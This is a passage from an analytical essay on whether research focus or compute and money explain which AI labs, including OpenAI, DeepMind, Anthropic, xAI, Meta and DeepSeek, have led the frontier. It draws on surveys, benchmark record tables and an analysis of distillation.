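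Later studies add little direct measurement. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews earlier research and also concludes that industrial and joint papers concentrate on a limited number of tasks and methods. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorted AI papers into 150 topics, found a U-shaped trend, and suggested that deep learning's dominance might explain it. It is therefore still uncertain whether the companies' range of topics has narrowed since large language models came to dominate the field.

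Counting research topics is also a limited test of progress towards general AI, because measured diversity can fall as systems become more general. A language model that translates, writes code and answers medical questions replaces many topics with one. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some diversity may only reflect inertia, or a lack of the skills and hardware needed to use the best methods.

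### Industry's influence on everyone else

Companies can affect the whole field's research direction even though universities publish more papers. In Klinger and colleagues' data, companies accounted for about 10% of participation in AI papers, but papers with a company author had 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for other papers. Company papers still had about twice as many citations after the researchers adjusted for year, topic and size of collaboration. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's papers on generative AI had 69,453 citations between 2020 and March 2025, more than the top four universities combined.

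Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's advantage in a 2023 article in *Science*, which Eastwood summarises in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. About 70% of people with a doctorate in AI went to work in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. Companies' models were on average 29 times as large as universities' models, and the largest model of any year came from industry 96% of the time. In 2021 the US government, excluding the Department of Defense, gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research, as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. The trend has continued, and by 2024 companies produced 90% of notable AI models.

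These figures show who has the resources, but they are weaker evidence of which problems those groups work on. The two are linked because industry increasingly sets the benchmarks. Ahmed worries that young researchers will follow these benchmarks instead of "thinking about things differently".

Thompson says the field has also concentrated because AI research is harder to divide up than drug research. Universities can look for new drug targets at a reasonable cost and leave the expensive trials to companies. But a new function for ChatGPT has to be built on top of the whole existing model, so a university that can't afford the model can't do its part of the work.

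### Small teams and large teams

Team size may matter as well as company size. For "Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology" (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams more often disrupted a field with something new, while large teams more often developed existing ideas.

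Their measure depends on what later papers cite. A disruptive paper replaces its predecessors, so later authors cite it without citing the papers it was based on. The formula is

D = (i − j)/(i + j + k)

where *i* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, *j* is the number that cite both it and its sources, and *k* is the number that cite only its sources. If *i* is 6 and *j* and *k* are 2 each, D is 0.4. The maximum of 1 means that everyone cites the new paper alone.

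Alexander Petersen and two colleagues objected in 2024 that longer reference lists lower the score for reasons unrelated to disruption. If two of the six authors in the example add one of the paper's sources to their references, *i* and *j* both become 4 and D falls to zero, although the paper has not changed. Petersen and his colleagues reanalysed the relationship between the score and team size and found it very small.

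Even if the original finding holds, it is weak evidence about companies as such, because a large company can employ many small teams. Three people at a university built AlexNet, and eight people, most of them at Google, introduced the Transformer. The finding would count against a company that moves its small teams into one huge project.

### Fewer papers and reorganised labs

Google DeepMind has also made it harder for others to learn from its research. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to the report, the lab now delays "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues before they can publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*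 (2025) quotes one of the lab's researchers: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

In the toy model at the start, good ideas spread to both labs, so only compute could explain the gap between them. If labs keep their ideas secret, a lead can come from ideas too. Secrecy also makes duplication more likely, since two labs that can't read each other's results may use compute on the same failed experiment. And it makes the diversity of research harder to measure. If a lab holds back its papers on language models, its published work will look more varied than its research as a whole.

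Meta has changed course more abruptly. In 2013 the company, then called Facebook, founded the laboratory FAIR to do open, long-term research under Yann LeCun. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI organisation, including some at FAIR, but spared the new group building its most advanced models, which suggests that those models were its priority. LeCun left soon afterwards. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) describes a major reorganisation of the research division while Meta was spending billions a year on AI. In spring 2026 the company also cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and reassigned another 7,000 employees. Those changes are not clear evidence of a choice against exploration, because they reached far beyond research.

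### When a narrow agenda pays

Large firms have paid for much broad research, including AlphaFold and LeCun's early work at Bell Labs. Google and Meta developed TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software that university researchers now use to build their own neural networks. Thompson doesn't think industry's success at AI research is "something to vilify", because it brings cheaper and better products.

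Concentrating on one research direction is an advantage if the direction is right. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3 by dividing its chips among ten unrelated methods. After AlexNet, image-recognition researchers abandoned many older techniques because they had found something that worked better, and their field became less diverse.

However, a lab can explore some alternatives with fairly little harm to its main model. Under the published Chinchilla formula, diverting 10% of training compute to other directions raises the main model's reducible loss by only 1.6%, and diverting half raises it by 11%. Even a 1.6% increase might make a lab lose first place in a close race, and the formula doesn't account for the skilled researchers who would also have to move. But a company that expects to compete for ten years gives up little by exploring, compared with what it would lose if its only direction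 stopped working.

The 10% must also be enough to show whether an alternative works. A method whose advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's did, can look much worse in a small test than it really is. Rich companies can afford larger tests than anyone else, but they lose much of that benefit if they explore alternatives only with small ones.

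## How focused labs and diversified firms have fared

If large firms drift towards safe projects and crowd onto the same problems, small labs devoted to general AI should have had an opportunity, and dozens tried to take it. Researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried to list every general AI project in 2017 and again in 2020. They made the lists before anyone knew how the projects would turn out, so the lists include the failures that histories of AI tend to leave out.

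### What became of 72 projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), which also searched company and software databases, found 72. Two of these projects, DeepMind and OpenAI, have since released the most capable model of their day. Both appear on both lists, so the success rate is 4% for the 2017 list and 3% for the 2020 list.

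Most of the others had very few resources. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and another 23 had between five and 15. Some were one person's hobby. Fitzgerald and colleagues rated only four as large, with about 50 people or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two brain-simulation projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Two of these four reached the frontier, and none of the other 68 did. If size had nothing to do with success, the chance that both would be among the four largest would be about 1 in 426.

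That number overstates how decisive resources were. The survey recorded size in 2020, after Google had bought DeepMind and Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI, and both companies presumably paid because the labs looked promising. The Human Brain Project was also well funded, but it spent its roughly €600 million over ten years on simulating and mapping the brain, which has not led to general AI.

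The small projects also mostly used different methods from the two winners. Several, such as Soar and ACT-R, were models of human thinking that researchers had built over decades from rules and memory stores, and the list also included Cyc. Since these projects had both little money and unusual methods, their lack of success doesn't show which held them back.

The surveys also show that aiming at general AI is not the same as making progress towards it. Fitzgerald and colleagues included deep-learning groups only if they said they were trying to build general AI. They put Google Brain in an appendix because it focused on narrow AI, although its researchers had helped introduce the Transformer three years earlier. They looked carefully for general-AI projects at Alibaba and found none, but in August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came within about six points of the record on the Epoch Capabilities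 Index. The survey also counted 39 other projects that used terms such as "AGI" and "superintelligence" but showed little sign of working on either.

### OpenAI's change of problem

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, of which it eventually received about $130 million. It spent roughly $30 million in 2017, including $7.9 million on cloud computing. DeepMind spent $442 million that year.

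At first the two labs worked on much the same problem. Both used games to train agents, programs that learn by trial and error to act in an environment. OpenAI's largest such project, OpenAI Five, learned to play the team video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. Training took ten months and about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The company's first GPT model, from June 2018, had taken about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/800 as much. So OpenAI was still using far more compute on a game than on language well after it had found the approach that made it famous.

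Language began as a side project at OpenAI. In 2017 Alec Radford and two colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. One unit in the network learned to track whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had given it labels. Radford then switched to the Transformer and to more varied text, which led to the first GPT and to GPT-2. Language overtook games in compute in 2020, when GPT-3 used almost five times as much as OpenAI Five. OpenAI had also taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, but it had closed its robotics team by 2021, partly because data was much easier to get in other fields.

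This history complicates Gwern's explanation that OpenAI won through conviction. OpenAI tried several problems before moving most of its resources to the one where results kept improving with scale. Its advantage was its willingness to concentrate once it had evidence, and with no existing business, it could do that without taking resources away from a product. OpenAI also reused its earlier work. PPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind OpenAI Five, later helped turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions.

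### DeepMind and Google Brain

DeepMind stayed with agents for longer, and it had good reason to, because its programs kept succeeding at harder games. They had learned to play Atari games from the screen image by 2013, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and reached the top level of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019.

DeepMind also had enough chips to train a large language model in 2017, but it used them on Go, where every game has a clear outcome to learn from. The resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, played Go superbly but could do nothing else. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training it had taken about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet. That is roughly half of what GPT-3 took in 2020.

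DeepMind also worked on language models. It described Gopher in December 2021, 19 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and Chinchilla the following spring. The two labs therefore differed mainly in how much they emphasized language.

The choice of problem does not explain the outcome at Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab. Besides the Transformer, Google researchers produced BERT, a language model that the company began using in its search engine in 2019. They built a chatbot, Meena, by January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, by 2021. Training LaMDA took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3. PaLM followed in April 2022, with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, eight times GPT-3's.

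Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $39.5 billion on research and development in 2022, while OpenAI's total costs that year were reportedly about $545 million. Alphabet's figure includes work on products as varied as phones and self-driving cars, but even 5% of it would have been more than three times OpenAI's costs.

Google spread its resources across many projects. Brain and DeepMind trained separate families of large models, with separate teams and separate shares of the company's chips. Brain also worked on vision, robotics, medicine, translation and hardware design. OpenAI could put most of its staff and compute into one line of models.

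### The decision to release a chatbot

Research focus can explain why GPT-3 came from OpenAI, but it is a weaker explanation for ChatGPT. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had already had a comparable system for more than a year. The model underlying ChatGPT was also closely related to models that OpenAI's paying customers had been using for months. The new parts were further training on conversations, a simple web page and free public access.

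Google's leaders told staff in December 2022 that the company had more to lose than a start-up if its chatbot gave false answers. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, and Daniel De Freitas had helped build LaMDA at Google and pushed for its public release. They had left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license that company's technology and bring both men back.

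A company's focus does not reliably predict whether it will release a model. Anthropic, a focused lab, had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back until the following March, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months in 2019. A company also needs a good enough product, as well as the willingness to release it. Meta, a large firm, released Galactica, a language model for science, two weeks before ChatGPT, but withdrew the public demo after three days because it invented facts and references.

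| | Choice of problem | Concentration of effort | Willingness to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Games and robotics first, then language | High from about 2020 | Paid access in 2020, free chatbot in 2022 |
| DeepMind | Mainly agents that learn in games, and science | Moderate, across several large projects | Described its language models in papers |
| Google Brain | Language early, among many other problems | Low | Used language models inside products, but opened no chatbot to the general public |

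Releasing ChatGPT did little at first to improve OpenAI's models, but it greatly increased the company's resources. The chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users after two months, and in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more, which paid for later research.

### Focused labs with rich partners

The three focused labs that set records each found a much richer partner first. DeepMind sold itself to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, a few weeks after publishing its Atari results. Its founders had raised far less from private investors than the lab later spent under Google.

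OpenAI's leaders had concluded by 2017 that donations could not pay for the computing they would need. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, left the board in February 2018 and warned later that year that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. In 2019 the lab set up a company that could take investors but capped their profits, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Microsoft also built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs.

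Former OpenAI employees, including several leaders of the GPT-3 work, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first funding round raised $124 million. Amazon committed up to $4 billion in September 2023 and the same again a year later. Google also invested billions, and both companies supply Anthropic with chips. *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November 2026, about 650 times the amount of its first round.

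These deals are strong evidence that focus alone was not enough. No lab has reached the frontier and stayed there on donations or ordinary start-up funding. The deals are also evidence that the rich partners lacked something, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google all had their own AI researchers. Google had two large labs and still bought a stake in Anthropic.

### Who has held the record

The table compares organisations' results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, grouping successive records by the same organisation. Epoch AI has published the score and release date of every model that was the best when it came out, starting with GPT-4 and continuing up to June 2026. Later rows use scores that Epoch AI reported separately.

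| Record held from | Organisation | Models | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 128.8 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 142.7 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 |
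| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 166, later revised to 169 |
| By 23 October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, tied | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 |
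| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |
| By 17 November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, roughly tied | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | About 174 |

Some of these leads were very short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September 2026, according to 李 (2026) in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, a Chinese report on the launch of GPT-6 Astra about a day later. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave the two models scores of 166 and 164. Epoch AI had raised both scores by October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the tie between Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Fable 5.2 its score of 174, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, treats Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as joint leaders.

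From GPT-4's release until 3 September 2026, OpenAI held the record for 1,020 of 1,269 days, or 80% of the time. Anthropic held it for 210 days and Google DeepMind for the remaining 39. By this count, labs founded to build general AI led for 97% of the period, and Google DeepMind, a lab inside a diversified firm, led for the other 3%.

Counting days in the lead exaggerates the differences between labs, though, because the second-best lab gets no credit, however close it is. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4's record by 0.3 points, but the 90% confidence interval for each score was more than six points wide. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it was 1.6 points behind the leader, or about six weeks of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

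The record also depends on what companies choose to release. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and the model doesn't appear in the main data. It scored 165 on Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, three points above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from the same month. If Anthropic had released it publicly, OpenAI might have lost the overall record two months sooner.

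### Google after the merger

Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 and had the new lab, Google DeepMind, work on a single family of models, Gemini. Gemini 1.0 Pro, released in December 2023, scored 117 on Epoch AI's list, nine points below GPT-4's score from nine months earlier. The list omits the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the true gap was probably smaller. Google first took the overall record in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost two years after the merger.

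Google's recovery is a case of a rich firm becoming more focused. Its organisation changed more than its wealth did. The merger ended the competition for chips between two labs and concentrated the company's effort on one model, and the threat from ChatGPT gave it a reason to release that model. People often credit the recovery to Google's resources, since it designs its own AI chips, owns its data centres and could pay for two years of catching up out of search profits. A start-up that fell as far behind might well have run out of money. But Google had the same advantages before 2023, when it was losing.

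Google's recovery has not been steady either. Nolan's sources blamed its delays in coding on its narrow focus on chat and search, which also left it without a new top model for much of 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes the model of that name as Google's first proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class in more than seven months. The model scored 53 on the firm's index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

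Four weeks later Google took first place on that index with a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). It came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent. Only selected users had access to it at the time. Rankings also vary with the test. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of professional tasks and called Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but still overrated.

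### xAI's purchase of a place near the front

Musk founded xAI in 2023, eight years after he helped found OpenAI. Its founding team had worked at DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and elsewhere. The company had no special research direction and trained large Transformers on text, as other labs did. It differed from them in how quickly it bought and installed hardware. In 2024 it raised $12 billion and put 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips into a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. It doubled the number of chips about three months later.

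Its models improved just as quickly. Grok 2 scored 130.8 in December 2024, and Grok 4 scored 146.9 in July 2025, only 0.6 points below the record. In two years, the company had nearly caught up with labs that had been working for ten or more.

This case is the strongest evidence for the importance of resources, but it depended on the most promising direction being public knowledge by 2023, when hundreds of people knew how to follow it. The same chips would have been much less useful to someone starting a lab in 2016, who would have had to choose among research on Dota, robot hands and product reviews.

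xAI has since slipped back. Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was 6.3 points behind the leader. By the end of 2025 the lab, now called SpaceXAI, had the smallest supply of compute among the five that Epoch AI tracks, so the others had caught up with its one advantage. It still does well on some tests. In October, Grok 4.7 scored higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on one benchmark of office work.

### Meta and the limits of spending

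Meta is the best test of whether a company can buy the lead, because it has spent as freely as anyone without ever holding the record. It came close in July 2024, when its largest Llama 3.1 model, trained on up to 16,000 H100 chips, scored 129.0 against a record of 130.0. Meta released the model for free, and many people expected the next one to catch up with the leaders.

Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025, 11.6 points below the record of 144.6. GPT-4.5, the best model without long reasoning at the time, scored 137.6, so Meta was 4.6 points behind on ordinary language models. The other seven points separated GPT-4.5 from the best reasoning model. OpenAI had shown the value of reasoning models seven months earlier, and Meta had none ready. More chips would not have closed that part of the gap unless Meta had changed what it used them for.

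The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because Maverick was fairly cheap to run and Meta was also training a much larger model, Behemoth. But the company postponed Behemoth and never released it.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by buying talent. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then offered researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs pay packages that reportedly reached $100 million or more. Meta's capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres, though much of that hardware serves its advertising and social networks.

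The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The table shows how far behind Meta and xAI were, both in points and in how much earlier another lab had released a higher-scoring model.

| Model | Released | Score | Points behind the record | Time since another model first scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 | 1 month |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 133.0 | 11.6 | 7 months |
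| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | 152.6 | 6.0 | 5 months |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | August 2026 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 months |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 146.9 | 0.6 | 3 months |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6 months |

The hiring campaign roughly halved Meta's gap in points but did not return the company to its mid-2024 position. Meta's models do better in some areas than these overall scores suggest. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that in September 2026 Muse Spark 1.3 scored 67 points as a coding agent, about level with GPT-6 Astra and three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. In October, a model called Muse Wonder, probably also Meta's, beat Gemini 4 Carbon on the office-work benchmark.

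Meta's results suggest that money can keep a company within about half a year of the frontier, because the company can hire people who already know the leading labs' methods. Those methods are some months old by the time the hires arrive. To take the lead, a lab has to discover some new methods itself or use the existing ones better than their inventors do. Meta might still manage that, since its new group is less than two years old.

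### Why the leaders are both focused and rich

Labs founded to build general AI have led almost continuously since 2023, but every one of those leaders also had billions of dollars. Because a focused lab that succeeds soon becomes rich, the list of record holders doesn't show whether focus or resources mattered more.

The toy model from the beginning shows how this hides the cause. In it, two labs start with one unit of compute each, but Lab A has chosen a problem twice as promising as Lab B's. Each year a lab's result equals the promise of its problem times its compute, and investors then give it ten units of compute for each point of that result.

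| Year | Lab A's compute | Lab A's result | Lab B's compute | Lab B's result | Lab A's lead | Share of the lead due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2-fold | None |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 4-fold | Half |
| 3 | 400 | 800 | 100 | 100 | 8-fold | Two-thirds |

As before, the shares are measured in doublings. The labs differ only in their choice of problem, yet someone who looks only at the third year will credit two-thirds of the lead to compute. The apparent importance of money grows as the race continues.

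It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit vision for what money made possible. If Lab B had started with a richer founder, it could have tried more problems, found the good one sooner and later credited its success to vision. OpenAI is partly such a case. Its $130 million in donations was small next to DeepMind's budget but far more than nearly all of the 72 surveyed projects ever had, and it paid for the years of work on Dota and robotics during which the language work began.

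DeepMind published its Atari results shortly before Google bought it, and OpenAI released GPT-2 five months before Microsoft first invested in the company. In both cases, a good result on a modest budget attracted the money for bigger results. Anthropic had no results of its own to show investors in 2021, but they knew its founders' work on GPT-3. xAI got its money first, on the strength of Musk's name and fortune, and produced good models later. So research success can attract resources, and resources can also buy a late entrant a place near the front, though only the first route has so far led to the record.

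Even this sequence is uncertain evidence, because investors talk to researchers, see private demonstrations and bet on reputations before results are published. A deal announced after a result may have been agreed before it, and a lab may get a good result because it expects the money and spends accordingly.

A better test would compare two labs that had the same research direction but different budgets, for reasons unrelated to their quality. OpenAI and Anthropic come closest. They share an origin and use very similar methods, and OpenAI has had more money for most of the time since they split. From Anthropic's first record in February 2024 until September 2026, OpenAI held the record for 668 days and Anthropic for 210. That is the expected result if resources decide between labs that work on the same problem. But by November 2026 the two were tied, although Anthropic still appeared to have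 less compute at the last count.

Google DeepMind fits that explanation badly. At the end of 2025 it had about as much compute as OpenAI and more than Anthropic, but it held the record for only 39 days. Compute at the five largest labs varied less than threefold, which is probably too little to decide their ranking. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, tripling training compute lowers a model's reducible loss by only 18%, and a lab can lose that advantage by releasing late, neglecting a skill or not trying a method in time. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, calls GPT-6 Astra the first model from Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre programme that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025. Astra took the record from Claude Fable 5.1 by two points, and Anthropic matched its score within weeks.

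## Whether a lab with a tenth of the compute can keep up

At the end of 2025, the five largest labs differed less than threefold in compute. Chinese labs face a much larger gap. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, according to Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Ho considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the compute could keep up. It could invent better methods than its rivals, copy theirs, or train on the outputs of their models. Any of these can save compute, but the gap narrows only if the richer labs save less. If a new method makes every lab twice as efficient, a lab with ten times the compute still has ten times the effective compute.

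### Inventing better methods

Scarcity may encourage invention, because a lab with few chips has a strong reason to look for methods that save compute. It may also be more willing to try an unusual design, because a failed run costs it far less money than it would cost a frontier lab, although the loss may be just as large a share of the smaller lab's budget.

Ho nevertheless expects rich labs to invent more. They can run more experiments and outbid others for researchers. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power. Some inventions also help a rich lab more. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers is about 2.1 times as large with ten times as much compute.

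The record supports Ho. Google and OpenAI, which both had a lot of compute, produced the Transformer, the first large language models, the best-known early scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Many inventions took little compute, so a lab with much less of it could have made some of them. But there are few precedents for such a lab relying on out-inventing its rivals.

### Copying what others have found

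Methods spread through gossip, researchers who change jobs, and outsiders who use public information to work out what a rival did. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one lab makes a breakthrough, others know they can do it too and work on it.

Copying can be fast. With only a rough outline of AlphaFold 2's design, a small academic team built a system within seven months, RoseTTAFold, that came fairly close to it. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and Ho estimates that it took about half the compute. Several labs also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some of them with several times less training compute. Ho has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the approach in about two weeks.

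Even a lab that could copy a method instantly would have to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Rich labs also copy poor ones, by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. So copying lets a poor lab keep competing, but it probably doesn't offset much of a tenfold gap in compute.

### Distillation

In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "coffee" 60%, "tea" 35% and "soup" 5% after "a cup of", the student learns that tea is a good alternative and soup a poor one. A rival company usually sees only the teacher's finished answers, so it has to train on those. People now call this distillation too, although it provides less information per token.

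DeepSeek tested the method with R1, its reasoning model, as the teacher. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. Alibaba had pretrained the largest Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens, about 4,500 times as many. The table gives scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
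|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Without distillation, a model would need several times as much pretraining compute to reach such scores on GPQA, and at least a hundred times as much on MATH. Because the saving varies so much between tests, it is a poor guide to general ability, so Ho looks at broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini in only 56% of comparisons. From such cases, Ho tentatively infers that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold.

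Chinese labs can collect enough text for distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used in its own test. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents to describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. It adds that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere.

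Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. But it can't by itself put a follower ahead, and a lab can't distil a model that its owner keeps private. Distilled models often do worse on factual recall and on skills outside the usual tests. They probably still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason across many kinds of task. Ho guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller without closing it.

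### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its estimate for o1 is ten times as high but speculative, because Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, R1 scored about 139, between o1-mini at 137 and o1 at 143.

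DeepSeek followed OpenAI's research direction but invented some of its own methods, including multi-head latent attention. A standard Transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory as it generates text. DeepSeek's version instead stores a short compressed list of numbers for each token, so the same chips can handle longer texts or more users.

Another method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. In PPO, the older reinforcement-learning method that OpenAI used, a second network predicts how well the model will do, and training favours answers that score above the prediction. GRPO does without the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and one of four answers is correct, the average is 0.25. The correct answer is 0.75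 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. After correcting for how spread out the rewards are, training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek published both methods, so richer labs could use them too.

The often-reported $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek's success covers only chip rental for training DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, at $2 for each of about 2.8 million chip-hours. It excludes salaries, R1's reinforcement learning and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and failed experiments. If final training took about 12% of DeepSeek's research compute, as it did at Z.ai, the total compute cost would have been roughly $45 million, about eight times the reported figure but still cheap by OpenAI's standards.

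DeepSeek has not stayed as close to the frontier. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's next flagship, V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the frontier, while the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report suggested a gap of two months. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on a test of abstract reasoning and 44% to its 78% on a private programming test. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times V4 Pro's, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 42% of the time.

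DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and a new design. The company says the model beats Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). An October update made the model faster and its answers shorter, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). These are the company's own claims, and its tests of V4 Pro made that model look six months more advanced than CAISI's tests did.

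### Working out the lag

Suppose a leader reaches some level of capability today, and a follower has a tenth of the compute. If the compute needed for that level falls *g*-fold each year, the follower gets there when *g* raised to the number of years equals 10. So

lag in years = ln 10 / ln *g*

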